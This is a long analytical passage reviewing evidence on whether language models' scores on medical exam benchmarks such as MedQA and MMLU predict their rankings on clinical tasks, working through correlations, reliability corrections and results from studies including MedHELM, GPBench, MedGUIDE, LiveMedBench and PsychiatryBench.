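### Whether exam scores put models in the wrong order

A gap between exam scores and clinical scores doesn't show whether models rank in the same order on both. To justify the review's word "misleading", we also need the correlation between exam and clinical scores across the same models.

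Arias-Duart and colleagues tested up to 12 open models and mostly found no positive correlation between accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions and performance on other medical tasks. Among the open-ended tasks, only writing clinical notes correlated positively with exam accuracy, and the correlation was weak. Summarizing records and matching questions correlated negatively, as did most of the other tasks with fixed answers. Diagnosis and treatment recommendations showed no clear relationship. The researchers suggest that summarizing needs little medical knowledge because the information is already in the text.

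The result is weaker evidence against exams than it seems. The reported correlations are for the smaller models, which probably differ too little in ability to give a strong correlation. The researchers also ran every test without the chat template, the formatting that marks which text comes from the user. They left it out for consistency, after finding that it lowered multiple-choice scores and raised open-ended ones. Models may differ in how much they depend on the template, which would distort their ranking on the open-ended tasks.

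Some of the scores do look inconsistent. On the open-ended version of the Spanish exam questions, an automatic grader gave Yi-1.5-9B 0.59 and the far larger Llama 3.1 70B 0.31. Even scores on two tests of the same skill, writing a clinical note from a conversation, did not correlate strongly.

Unreliable tests produce weak correlations even when the underlying abilities are closely related. The standard formula is

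observed r = true r × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2),

where reliability is the correlation to expect between two equivalent versions of a test. Suppose the true correlation between exam ability and note-writing is 0.8, the exam has a reliability of 0.9 and the note-writing test only 0.4. The observed correlation would then be 0.8 × √0.36, or 0.48.

Xiong, Fisher and colleagues (2026) worked with reviewers at the US Food and Drug Administration on *FDARxBench*, which asks about 700 official drug labels. Of its questions, 3,400 require the model to combine two sections of a label. Across ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, scores on these multi-step questions had a Pearson correlation of −0.41 with MedQA scores. Xiong and colleagues take this as a sign that MedQA rewards memorized knowledge, while their questions require inference from a text.

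They also caution that, with ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 in either direction to be statistically significant. There are also reasons to doubt the measure. GPT-4o-mini wrote the questions, and it came first when the models received only the relevant passages, scoring 82% to GPT-5.2's 81% and Claude Opus's 73%. The test may therefore partly reward answers that resemble GPT-4o-mini's own. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the grader could mark an answer wrong for being fuller than the reference. People also checked 15 multi-step answers, and the grader agreed with their consensus on 11. The task itself, comparing drug labels for regulators, is also quite different from treating patients.

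The published scores for GPBench and MedHELM allow similar calculations. In the table, the figure for FDARxBench is Pearson's r, the others are Spearman's rho, and the intervals use Fisher's method.

| Exam | Other measure | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | FDARxBench multi-step questions | 10 | −0.41 | −0.82 to 0.30 |
| GPBench exam | GPBench written cases | 10 | 0.22 | −0.47 to 0.75 |
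| GPBench exam | GPBench history-taking | 9 | 0.00 | −0.66 to 0.66 |
| MedQA | Average of the 33 MedHELM benchmarks that are not exams | 9 | 0.80 | 0.29 to 0.96 |

GPBench provides the best evidence for this view on how models rank. Scores on its exam hardly predict which models do well on the clinical cases, and they don't predict which do well at history-taking. Noisy grading doesn't easily explain this, because the two clinical tests rank the nine models similarly (rho = 0.83). They agree partly because they use the same 70 cases.

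But the low correlation seems to come from mixing two groups of models. The five models from Chinese developers rank in the same order on the written cases as on the exam, while the rho among the five American models is 0.5. The American models did worse on the exam than their case scores would suggest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 58% on this Chinese-language exam, below the small Qwen2.5-7B, although it scored 86% on MedQA in the MedHELM study. The Chinese models may have seen more Chinese exam material in training. Groups of five are too small to be conclusive, but the pattern suggests that exam scores may rank similarly trained models well but compare models trained on different data unfairly.

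In MedHELM, MedQA scores were a much better predictor of performance on other benchmarks. The model with the highest MedQA score, o3-mini, also ranked first on average across the 33 other benchmarks, and the remaining models came in a similar order on both measures. Replacing MedQA with the average of the study's four exam benchmarks lowers the rho to 0.64, largely because DeepSeek R1 did badly on one of them.

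Bedi and colleagues themselves conclude the opposite, that general benchmarks can't reliably predict performance on medical tasks. They compared each model's percentile in MedHELM with its percentile on LM Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two replies. Gemini 2.0 Flash was in the 86th percentile on LM Arena but the 44th in MedHELM. But LM Arena ranked 224 models and MedHELM only nine, nearly all of them strong. Six of the nine have a published LM Arena rank, all in the top 45. Even if MedHELM had ranked those six first, in the same order as LM Arena, the last of them would have fallen from the 80th percentile to the 44th. The six models' actual ranks on the two benchmarks have a rho of 0.54, which is moderate and, with so few models, very uncertain.

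An average over 33 benchmarks can also hide large differences between tasks. Among the same nine models, MedQA scores correlate with scores for writing treatment plans (rho = 0.60) but not with scores for predicting a particular future event from a coded patient record (rho = −0.26). GPT-4o mini had the lowest MedQA score of the nine but the highest score for predicting events, at 0.91, while DeepSeek R1 scored 0.22. The small Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.81, so the task may mostly reward a habit of giving the more common answer. MedQA would have been a poor guide for a department choosing a model to make such predictions, though this test might have been a poor guide too.

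## How strong the correlation is when many studies are pooled

GPBench and MedHELM each compared about ten models, too few to estimate a correlation precisely. *Questioning Our Questions* (Kim and Yoon, 2025) pooled 702 results from 168 papers, covering 85 models and 195 clinical tasks. The Spearman correlation with clinical performance was 0.59 for MedQA and 0.52 for MMLU. MedQA and MMLU scores correlated much more strongly with each other, at 0.91 across the 77 models with scores on both.

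A correlation of 0.5 to 0.6 is higher than skeptics would expect, but lower than one would expect if a single ability determined performance on both general and clinical tests. But several features of the pooled data raise or lower the figure.

### How Kim and Yoon combined the studies

Kim and Yoon searched for papers on language models in medicine published between January 2023 and January 10, 2025, and found 19,322. After filtering these by title, they used Phi-4, a small language model, to screen abstracts and full texts for studies that compared at least three models. They checked the remaining papers by hand and left out evaluations with fewer than 20 test cases. For each model on each task, they kept one score, preferably from the simplest prompting method, and converted it to a 0 to 100 scale.

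Many papers did not name the exact version of a commercial model. For these, Kim and Yoon assumed the model was the newest version available three months before the journal received the paper or, for conference papers, six months before publication. A wrong guess would pair a clinical result with another version's benchmark scores.

The benchmark scores came from papers, technical reports and developers' model descriptions, and covered nine medical and six general benchmarks. About 42% of the medical scores and 41% of the general ones were missing, so Kim and Yoon imputed them. Their method first fills each gap with the benchmark's median, then predicts each missing score from the model's other scores, repeating the prediction up to 50 times. To check the method, they hid a tenth of the known scores and estimated them the same way. The average error was 2.0 points for medical benchmarks and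 4.2 points for general ones.

They then correlated benchmark scores with clinical scores within each task, so that a score on an easy quiz was never compared with one on a hard set of vignettes. For the pooled figure, they weighted each task by the logarithm of its number of test cases, so a task with 1,000 cases had less than twice the weight of a task with 50.

### School arithmetic predicts about as well as MMLU

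The table shows Spearman's rho between each benchmark and clinical performance, first with the imputed scores and then without them. The last column is the share of models in the benchmark data that had no recorded score.

| Benchmark | rho with imputed scores | rho with recorded scores only | Scores missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 0.588 | 0.603 | 7% |
| MMLU Medical Genetics | 0.562 | 0.607 | 57% |
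| MMLU College Medicine | 0.550 | 0.587 | 55% |
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 0.545 | 0.557 | 54% |
| MMLU Clinical Knowledge | 0.542 | 0.607 | 55% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.540 | 0.567 | 32% |
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 0.539 | 0.597 | 17% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.524 | 0.522 | 46% |
| MMLU, whole test | 0.518 | 0.515 | 8% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 0.446 | 0.551 | 52% |
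| MMLU College Biology | 0.446 | 0.453 | 54% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 0.423 | 0.258 | 57% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.404 | 0.166 | 48% |
| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 0.390 | 0.382 | 28% |
| MMLU Anatomy | 0.297 | 0.543 | 56% |

GSM8K, which contains no medicine, and a programming test both predict clinical results about as well as MMLU does, probably because the same models do well on all three. GSM8K and MMLU have a rank correlation of 0.89 across 84 models. Most of MMLU's predictive power in these data therefore seems to come from the general factor, and little from its medical questions. Kim and Yoon estimated missing GSM8K scores partly from MMLU scores, but this doesn't seem to explain the match, because GSM8K still predicts slightly better than MMLU when only recorded scores are used.

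A high MMLU score is a sign of a capable model, and in 2023 and 2024 capable models tended to do better on clinical tests. The score is much weaker evidence that the model knows a particular clinical department's specialty.

Medical content may still add some predictive value. MedQA and four of the six MMLU medical subsets have the highest correlations in the table, although they exceed GSM8K's by at most 0.05. Kim and Yoon call MedQA the most predictive benchmark, but two of the MMLU subsets are marginally ahead of it when imputed scores are excluded.

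The figures near the bottom of the table are less reliable. Anatomy ranks last when imputed scores are included, but more than half of its scores are imputed, and its correlation rises from 0.30 to 0.54 without them. The correlation for MMLU-Pro instead falls from 0.40 to 0.17. Perhaps the models with recorded MMLU-Pro scores were mostly recent and similar in ability, which would weaken the correlation by restricting the range of scores. Either way, the table is a poor basis for preferring MMLU to the harder MMLU-Pro.

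Kendall's tau is 0.52 for MedQA, 0.46 for GSM8K and 0.44 for MMLU. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that two tests rank in the same order is (1 + tau)/2, which gives 76%, 73% and 72%. Someone using MMLU scores to choose between two models from one of these studies would pick the better one about seven times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

### Which tasks and specialties MedQA predicts

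Kim and Yoon also calculated the correlation separately by task type, specialty and source of the test cases, but only for MedQA. The results for MMLU may well be similar, since the two benchmarks rank models in much the same order.

| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | rho with MedQA |
|---|---|---|
| **By type of task** | | |
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 |
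| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 |
| Information extraction | 13 | 0.28 |
| **By specialty** | | |
| Orthopedics and procedural medicine | 9 | 0.87 |
| Pediatrics and genetic disorders | 4 | 0.82 |
| Neurology and psychiatry | 6 | 0.72 |
| Dermatology and imaging | 10 | 0.62 |
| Other | 11 | 0.59 |
| Emergency and critical care | 8 | 0.48 |
| Oncology | 8 | 0.45 |
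| General internal medicine | 22 | 0.38 |

Rho varied by source, from 0.76 for board examinations (19 tasks) to 0.66 for quizzes (20), 0.58 for patients' common questions (8), 0.54 for clinical vignettes (34) and 0.36 for other material (13). These 94 tasks are less than half of the 195. The average of the five figures, weighted by number of tasks, is 0.59, so the headline correlation for MedQA is probably based on the same 94 tasks.

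At face value, MedQA scores predict performance well on treatment and diagnosis but poorly on extracting facts from a record. The specialty figures are harder to believe, because it would be strange for a general licensing exam to predict performance far better in orthopedics than in general internal medicine.

This may be because each task included only 3.6 models on average. With three models and no ties, rho can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so swapping two adjacent models in a perfectly matched ranking lowers it from 1 to 0.5. An average of about 0.6 can also combine very different results. For example, ten tasks would average 0.6 if six had a rho of 1, two had 0.5 and two had −0.5.

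If the real tasks vary as much as those ten, the standard error is about 0.26 for a group of five tasks, 0.19 for nine and 0.12 for 22. Chance alone would then be likely to produce a spread as wide as the one across the eight specialty groups, so the correlations of 0.87 for orthopedics and 0.45 for oncology give little reason to think that general benchmarks predict performance better in orthopedics than in oncology. Among the task types, only information extraction stands out, at roughly two standard errors below the rest.

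### Why 0.59 may be too high or too low

Kim and Yoon describe their outcome as real-world clinical performance, but 66% of the results come from multiple-choice questions and 39% from board examinations or quizzes, so much of the pooled correlation is between one exam and another. The shared format doesn't seem to explain much of the correlation, since rho was 0.60 for the 69 multiple-choice tasks and 0.55 for the 25 tasks that experts rated. The source of the cases may matter more. Rho was 0.76 for board examinations and 0.54 for vignettes, although that difference could also be due to chance.

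The choice of models probably raises the correlation too. OpenAI's GPT models account for more than half of the results, and they range from GPT-3.5 to the much stronger GPT-4o. In many of the comparisons, a benchmark may have needed to do little more than separate GPT-3.5 from GPT-4. The data contain no reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, and no models released since the start of 2025. The correlation is likely to be weaker for a department choosing among similar recent models.

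Other features make 0.59 too low. With only three or four models per task, the average rho falls short of the value that a long list of models would give. For n models without ties, the expected value is

average rho = [3 × tau + (n − 2) × rho for a long list] / (n + 1).

With an average rho of 0.588, a tau of 0.52 and n = 3.6, the estimated correlation for a long list of models is about 0.7. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that the models in each study are a fair sample of the longer list.

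Noise in the clinical scores lowers the correlation further. Suppose a study tests each model on 50 cases and the models get about 70% right. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3/50), or about 6.5 percentage points. If the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points, the reliability of the scores is 8²/(8² + 6.5²), or about 0.6, which means that about 40% of the variance in the measured scores is noise.

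Rearranging the earlier formula for unreliable tests gives an estimate of the correlation without this noise. With a reliability of 0.95 for the benchmark and 0.6 for the clinical scores, an observed correlation of 0.59 becomes 0.59/√(0.95 × 0.6), or about 0.78. The formula is for Pearson's r, so the result here is approximate. The corrected figure is closer to what a department needs, because it concerns a model's performance over a very large number of patients.

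But the reliability of 0.6 is an assumption, and a reliability of 0.9 would raise the correlation only to 0.64. If we start from the long-list figure of 0.7, correcting for a reliability of 0.6 would give more than 0.9, so a guess about reliability can turn a moderate correlation into a nearly perfect one. The clinician agreement of 0.43 that Bedi and colleagues measured can't be used as the reliability here, because it applies to ratings of individual answers, and a model's average over many answers is steadier. Correcting for reliability also doesn't help if the clinical test measures the wrong thing.

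Another of Kim and Yoon's results suggests that the noise is considerable. They fitted a statistical model that estimates each language model's clinical ability after adjusting for task type, case source and scoring method. The estimates for GPT-4 and GPT-4o were at or above the average for doctors, which is encouraging, though the tests were mostly exam-like. But the small Llama 3.1 8B also ranked above Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is hard to believe. Kim and Yoon warn that the Llama estimate is very uncertain because few comparisons connect that model with the others.

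### Testing 71 models on the same questions

In *Measuring Competency, Not Performance*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2025) avoided missing benchmark scores by testing every model themselves. They gave 71 models the same 1,100 multiple-choice questions, 100 in each of 11 medical topics, drawn from MedQA, MedMCQA and the harder MedXpertQA. Accuracy ranged from 15% for a small programming model to 75% for GPT-5. They then compared the accuracy ranking with rankings from ten outside evaluations.

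Two of these use votes on medical questions from LM Arena, and two use MedHELM scores. Five come from MEDIC, a set of tests that Kanithi, Christophe and colleagues introduced in *MEDIC* (2024). The last comes from a site that Wu, Wu and colleagues describe in *MedArena* (2026), where clinicians submit their own questions and choose between two models' answers. In the table, p is the probability of a tau at least as far from zero as the one shown if the two rankings were unrelated.

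| Outside evaluation | Models in common | Kendall's tau | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Arena, all users' votes | 36 | 0.57 | below 0.01 |
| LM Arena, votes by experts | 21 | 0.44 | below 0.01 |
| MEDIC, refusing harmful medical requests | 14 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| MEDIC, writing notes from consultations | 14 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| MEDIC, note summaries | 14 | −0.30 | 0.16 |
| MEDIC, open-ended questions | 12 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
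| MEDIC, HealthBench conversations | 8 | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| MedHELM, all tasks | 6 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| MedHELM, administration | 6 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| MedArena, clinicians' votes | 3 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The highest values deserve little weight because they come from the smallest samples. The perfect agreement with MedArena, for example, involves only three models. Among the larger samples, the tau of 0.57 for users' votes is close to the 0.52 that Kim and Yoon found for MedQA. But votes are an imperfect measure of clinical quality. On MedArena, about a third of the reasons clinicians gave for their choices concerned depth and detail, and only about a fifth concerned accuracy.

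Taken alone, the result for note summaries could be due to chance, because with 14 models tau has a standard error of about 0.2 when two rankings are unrelated. But the gap between −0.30 and 0.57 is nearly four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it, even though these are the lowest and highest values among the larger samples. The gap is better evidence of a difference between tasks than Kim and Yoon's breakdowns.

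Part of the difference may come from how MEDIC scores a summary. A language model writes yes/no questions based on the original document and tries to answer them from the summary alone. It then writes questions based on the summary and tries to answer them from the document. The summary loses points if it omits information, contradicts the document or includes something the document doesn't support, and it gains points for being short. A correct inference that isn't stated in the document therefore lowers the score, as an invention would. Stronger models might make more such inferences, and knowledge that helps them on exams would then lower their summary scores.

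Luo and colleagues also tried to get more information out of the exam answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates a model's ability along with the properties of each question:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Correct answers count for more on questions where a is high. On the six outside evaluations with p below 0.10, ranking models by θ did better than ranking them by accuracy in four cases and tied in two. But the typical gain in tau was only 0.03, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Better scoring of the exam therefore does little to make its rankings match those on other tasks.

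### A link that depends on the task

These results suggest that exam scores predict performance on some clinical tasks well and on others hardly at all, which falls between the two main views. Luo and colleagues interpret their results the same way. They argue that the correlation is strongest for tasks that need clinical reasoning and disappears where medical knowledge matters little, as in summarizing notes.

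Their explanation fits only some of the results. Refusing a harmful request takes little clinical reasoning, yet its tau is 0.51, compared with 0.46 for open-ended medical questions. Arias-Duart and colleagues attributed their negative correlation on summarizing to the answer already being in the text. That explanation fits better, and it would also explain why Kim and Yoon's lowest figure by type of task is for information extraction. Noise alone would not produce this pattern, because it pulls a correlation toward zero and would make it negative only by chance.

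Kanithi and colleagues conclude that exam knowledge does not reliably predict performance on practical tasks such as clinical calculation and database queries. For clinical calculation, the model reads a patient's note and works out a dose or a risk score. For database queries, it turns a question about patient records into a working query, or declines if the records don't contain the answer. The median score was above 75% on the exams and below 40% on these tasks.

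Kanithi and colleagues published exam and task scores for 11 models. Across these models, the rank correlation between MedQA and clinical calculation is 0.81 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.95), so MedQA ranks models well on this task. The correlation between MedQA and database queries is only 0.27 (95% interval −0.39 to 0.75). Most of the difference comes from two models, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B, which had the best database scores but were near the bottom on MedQA. Without them, the database query correlation rises to 0.84.

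The two GPT-OSS models' low MedQA scores may be misleading. Both are reasoning models, but Kanithi and colleagues didn't let models reason before answering, and instead counted the option each model gave the highest probability as its answer. In Luo and colleagues' study, which allowed a little reasoning, GPT-OSS-120B came fourth of 71 models, well ahead of DeepSeek V3.1. DeepSeek V3.1 had beaten it by 13 points on MedQA in the Kanithi study. Some apparent differences between tasks may therefore come from how researchers tested the models.

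*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) tests ten models in Chinese at three levels. Scores ranged from 0.975 to 0.997 for knowledge of guidelines, 0.292 to 0.658 for standardized cases and 0.182 to 0.447 for scenarios based on real laboratory data. The rankings varied between levels, which is consistent with the intermediate view. But a similar caution applies here, because the knowledge scores are so close together that small errors could easily reorder the models.

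The benchmark is more useful for showing where models fail. On its real-world scenarios, models averaged 0.770 for identifying the relevant clinical information, but only 0.165 for matching it to evidence and 0.160 for making recommendations. A model can recall a guideline almost perfectly and still fail to apply it to a patient.

A department that wants help with diagnosis can reasonably use exam scores to shorten a list of very different models, but the available evidence gives no reason to prefer a higher-scoring model for summarizing its records.

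## Whether the correlation holds within a specialty, for diagnosis and treatment

A correlation pooled across specialties can hide large differences between them. The most direct test within one specialty is to give the same models an MMLU subset and tasks from that specialty. *MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) did this with 25 models and 7,747 questions based on cancer guidelines. Scores on these questions had a rank correlation of 0.85 with scores on MMLU Professional Medicine. Kim and Yoon found a correlation of only about 0.55 for the same subset across many specialties.

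### How a cancer guideline becomes a question

The guidelines come from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers. Many of its recommendations are decision trees, which branch on facts such as earlier treatment or the time to relapse and end in a recommended next step. Li and colleagues used 55 of these trees, covering 17 cancers.

1. GPT-4o listed every path from the start of a tree to an endpoint, and people checked the paths.
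2. A language model received a path without its endpoint and wrote a description of a patient who would follow it. Fourteen models shared this work.
3. The question asks for the next step in this patient's care. The correct answer is the endpoint of the path, and the wrong options are the other endpoints of the same tree.
4. Automatic graders rated each question on ten criteria, such as clinical plausibility, and about half of the original 16,000 passed.

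The wrong options are therefore real recommendations for other patients with the same cancer. To choose correctly, a model has to identify which details of the case matter, as an oncologist would.

The published examples are less demanding than this design suggests. In one, the correct next step for a man with relapsed leukemia is arsenic trioxide, and the case description already mentions a plan to give him six cycles of it. Another is about whether to consider irradiating a boy's lungs, and the correct option is to consider it. GPT-4.1, the best model in the study, got this one wrong. The filter may have missed such flaws because the clinical ratings behind it came from one third-year medical student and five people in research fields such as biology and epidemiology. If many questions give away their answers, the test partly measures careful reading, which would raise its correlation with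 almost any general benchmark.

### What lies behind the 0.85

Li and colleagues also compared the cancer scores with scores on IFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions. Each of its 541 prompts includes rules that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The intervals in the table are for Spearman's rho and use Fisher's method.

| Comparison test | Spearman's rho | 95% interval | Kendall's tau | Pearson's r |
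|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Professional Medicine | 0.85 | 0.68 to 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| IFEval | 0.71 | 0.44 to 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

IFEval contains no medical questions, yet models' scores on it predict fairly well how they rank on cancer decisions, much as scores on school arithmetic predicted clinical results in Kim and Yoon's data. One would expect this if a general factor accounts for much of the correlation.

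The MMLU subset should improve a department's prediction of how a model will do on the cancer questions, even if the department already knows how well the model follows instructions. The partial correlation between MMLU and the cancer questions, controlling for IFEval, depends on how closely MMLU and IFEval correlate with each other. If that correlation is anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9, the partial correlation is between 0.66 and 0.75.

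What it adds may be medical knowledge, but it may also be the multiple-choice format, which MMLU shares with the cancer questions and IFEval doesn't. Both tests reward a model for comparing options and picking a letter. In the one-factor formula, a shared format adds a second product to the expected correlation:

r₁₂ = λ₁ × λ₂ + m₁ × m₂,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two tests' loadings on skill with the format. If both were 0.3, an invented figure, the format would contribute 0.09, and the correlation with an otherwise identical cancer test without options would be 0.76. Comparing the cancer scores with MMLU's law questions, which have the same format but no medicine, would help to separate the two explanations.

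The models varied widely in ability, which also raises the correlation. Accuracy on the cancer questions ranged from 17% for Meditron 7B, an older model trained on medical text, to 64% for GPT-4.1. A tau of 0.68 means the two tests rank 84% of pairs in the same order, but many of these pairs compare a small model with a much larger one. The six best models scored within seven points of one another. MMLU Professional Medicine is too short to rank them reliably, since its margin of error is three or four points.

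For a department choosing among those six models, supplying the guideline may matter more than which model it picks. When Li and colleagues put the correct decision tree in the prompt, the best score rose from 64% to 78%, a gain about twice as large as the gap between the first and sixth models. A small model trained to select the right tree did so 98% of the time. Even with the correct tree, though, the best model got more than a fifth of the questions wrong.

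### Whether models rank the same way in different specialties

If models rank in much the same order in every specialty, a result from oncology or an average over all medicine would also be useful in cardiology. *LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this from 38 models and 2,756 patient cases in 38 specialties. The cases came from four online medical communities where verified doctors had answered them. The models replied in free text, and GPT-4.1 graded the replies against criteria that another model had derived from the doctors' answers.

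Yan and colleagues computed Pearson's r between the models' scores for every pair of specialties. Cardiology, infectious disease, hematology, and pulmonary and critical care all correlated with one another above 0.9. Pathology and radiation oncology had lower correlations with the rest. They suggest that the first group often appears together in training data, while pathology and radiation oncology require knowledge specific to those fields.

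A low correlation can also come from having too few cases. The three largest specialties have 375, 210 and 205 cases, and the other 35 average 56. Suppose one specialty has 150 cases and its scores have a reliability of 0.95. Noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of cases, so a second specialty with only 15 cases would have ten times as much, and its reliability would be about 0.66. The expected correlation between the two specialties would then be at most √(0.95 × 0.66), or 0.79, even if the models' underlying skill were the same in both. If the second specialty had five cases, the limit would be 0.61.

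Yan and colleagues did not test this explanation. One test would be to split a specialty's cases at random into two halves and correlate the models' scores on them. If scores on the two halves correlate strongly with each other but not with scores on cardiology, the specialty probably does draw on distinct knowledge. If they correlate only weakly with each other, there are too few cases to tell.

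Pathology and radiation oncology may be poorly represented for another reason, which is that Yan and colleagues discarded every discussion that required an image, and both specialties rely heavily on slides or scans. The remaining cases may not be typical of either field.

The correlations above 0.9 need some caution too, because the same grader marked every specialty. A model that writes the kind of reply the grader favors will gain points in all of them. The overall ranking has some surprising results, such as the open model GPT-OSS-120B (25%) placing above Gemini 3 Pro (18%). In a check on 50 cases, the automatic scores correlated at only 0.54 with those of two physicians.

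Still, if models rank similarly in two specialties, a benchmark that predicts performance in one should also predict it in the other, though how well can vary widely. For example, if MMLU correlated at 0.6 with performance in cardiology, and performance in cardiology correlated at 0.9 with performance in hematology, the correlation between MMLU and hematology could be anywhere from 0.19 to 0.89. A reasonable guess would be 0.54, the product of the two known correlations. Yan and colleagues did not compare their scores with MMLU, and Li and colleagues did so only for cancer care. Neither study shows how well MMLU predicts performance in ophthalmology, radiology or anesthesiology, so a department in one of these fields would have to test the models on its own cases.

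### From reading a case to recommending treatment

In Kim and Yoon's pooled data, MedQA scores predicted how models ranked on treatment at least as well as on diagnosis, although the treatment figure came from only five tasks. In absolute terms, though, models tend to do well at finding the relevant facts in a case and much worse at deciding what to do about them.

*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* shows this most clearly in its 365 real-world scenarios. Each consists of a complete laboratory report with little background and no stated question. In one, the model has to recognize from the results that a patient with fatty liver disease needs to be assessed for the risk of liver scarring. The ten models earned 39% of the available points for calculations and 37% for applying evidence to the patient. These scores fell between their high scores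 for finding information and their low scores for recommendations, which covered further tests, referral, follow-up and treatment.

A high overall score did not guarantee good recommendations. Baichuan-M4, a medical model, had the highest overall score on the benchmark but the lowest score for recommendations, at 8%. GPT-5.6-sol had the highest recommendation score, at 25%. The knowledge questions did not help predict recommendation scores, because all ten models answered nearly all of those questions correctly. The models also ranked differently on the two kinds of scenario. Scores on the real-world reports had a rank correlation of only 0.19 with scores on short cases that stated the clinical question, though with ten models the interval runs from −0.51 to 0.73.

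The lowest scores probably exaggerate the problem. A response earned points for matching evidence, the other low-scoring step, only if it stated the relevant rule and named a source, usually a Chinese guideline. The prompts asked only for an interpretation of the case, so a model could reach the right conclusion and still lose these points. Models may have lost some points for recommendations for the same reason, since a model asked to interpret a report may not propose a treatment. The researchers did not test physicians on the scenarios, so it is unclear how many points a good doctor would earn.

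A study of heart disease prevention isolates the step at which models fail. Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, gave 11 models 30 vignettes, each in Portuguese and English. The models had to assign each patient to one of three risk categories, which guide how intensively doctors treat the patient. This takes several steps:

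1. Extract facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking status from the note.
2. Decide whether SCORE2, a European formula for the ten-year risk of a first heart attack or stroke, applies. Patients with certain conditions, such as diabetes, go directly into a category.
3. Calculate the risk.
4. Convert the result into a category, using thresholds that depend on age.

All 11 models were nearly perfect at the first step, scoring 0.97 to 0.99 on a measure that penalizes both missed and false facts. They were much less accurate at assigning the final risk categories. Ferreira Santos and colleagues measured agreement with a panel of three cardiologists by weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. An error of two categories counts four times as much as an error of one. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.69, and GPT-5 Nano lowest, at 0.40.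 Ten of the 11 models underestimated risk more often than they overestimated it, which could leave patients with too little preventive treatment.

For the 20 vignettes where the SCORE2 formula applied, Ferreira Santos and colleagues then calculated the score in a spreadsheet from the facts each model had extracted and assigned the category by rule.

| Model | Kappa for the model's own category | Kappa after external calculation |
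|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Grok-3 | 0.27 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.15 | 0.87 |

Most of the errors therefore came from calculating the risk and applying the rules, and few came from misreading the note. Some models also gave inconsistent answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5's category matched its own risk estimate in only 15 of 40 outputs. The prompt left out the formula and thresholds to test whether the models could recall them, but a hospital could supply a calculator. With a calculator, the weakest model did almost as well as the best, so a benchmark ranking would be of little use in choosing between them.

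Eight clinicians classified the same vignettes and did no better than the models overall. Their pooled kappa was 0.52, with individual results from 0.15 to 0.93, and eight of the 11 models scored at least 0.52. However, six of the models made two-category errors, while none of the clinicians did. The study is too small to rank models with similar scores. GPT-4o came first, but it scored only 0.01 higher than the newer GPT-5, and even the intervals for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano overlap.

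### Psychiatry, where experts often disagree

The cardiologists started from a formula and a set of thresholds, and they initially disagreed on only three of the 30 vignettes. Psychiatrists have fewer such rules to work from. The 203 questions in *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (Lamparth, Grabb and colleagues, 2025), written by psychiatric clinicians, allow for this. The 50 diagnosis and 47 treatment questions each have one correct answer out of five, which a second clinician checked. Questions about urgency and record-keeping can have several reasonable answers.

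For those questions, eight clinicians rated every option from 0 to 100. Their agreement varied from slightly worse than chance on some questions to fairly close on others. Lamparth and colleagues kept the disputed questions and converted the ratings into preferences. The basic formula gives the probability that a clinician prefers option i to option j:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^(βⱼ − βᵢ)),

where β measures an option's general appeal to the clinicians. If one option's β is higher by 1, about 73% of comparisons favor it. An ordinary answer key would mark the other option wrong, although more than a quarter of comparisons favor it. When a key treats such choices as settled, part of a model's score depends on whose opinion the key reflects, and this weakens the correlation with any other test.

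In *PsychiatryBench*, Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 5,188 items from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. Their results can be used to compare exam knowledge with diagnosis and treatment within psychiatry. Two parts of the benchmark, a set of multiple-choice questions and a set called Exams, resemble exams. Other parts require open answers about patients, and a language model scores each answer by its similarity to the textbook's. The rank correlations below come from the published scores.

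| Clinical task | rho with the Exams set | rho with the multiple-choice set |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Treatment | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Treatment follow-up | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Management plan | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Most of these correlations are moderate to strong, even though the exam questions have fixed answers and the clinical tasks don't. The clearest exception is the correlation of 0.29 between the Exams set and treatment. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on the Exams set but twelfth on treatment, while MedGemma, a medical model, came thirteenth on the Exams set and fifth on treatment. This is weak evidence that exam knowledge helps more with diagnosis than with treatment, because the multiple-choice set shows no such difference. Ten of the 15 models were also within five points of one another on treatment, so small grading errors could easily reorder them. With 15 models, the 95% interval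 around 0.29 runs from −0.27 to 0.70.

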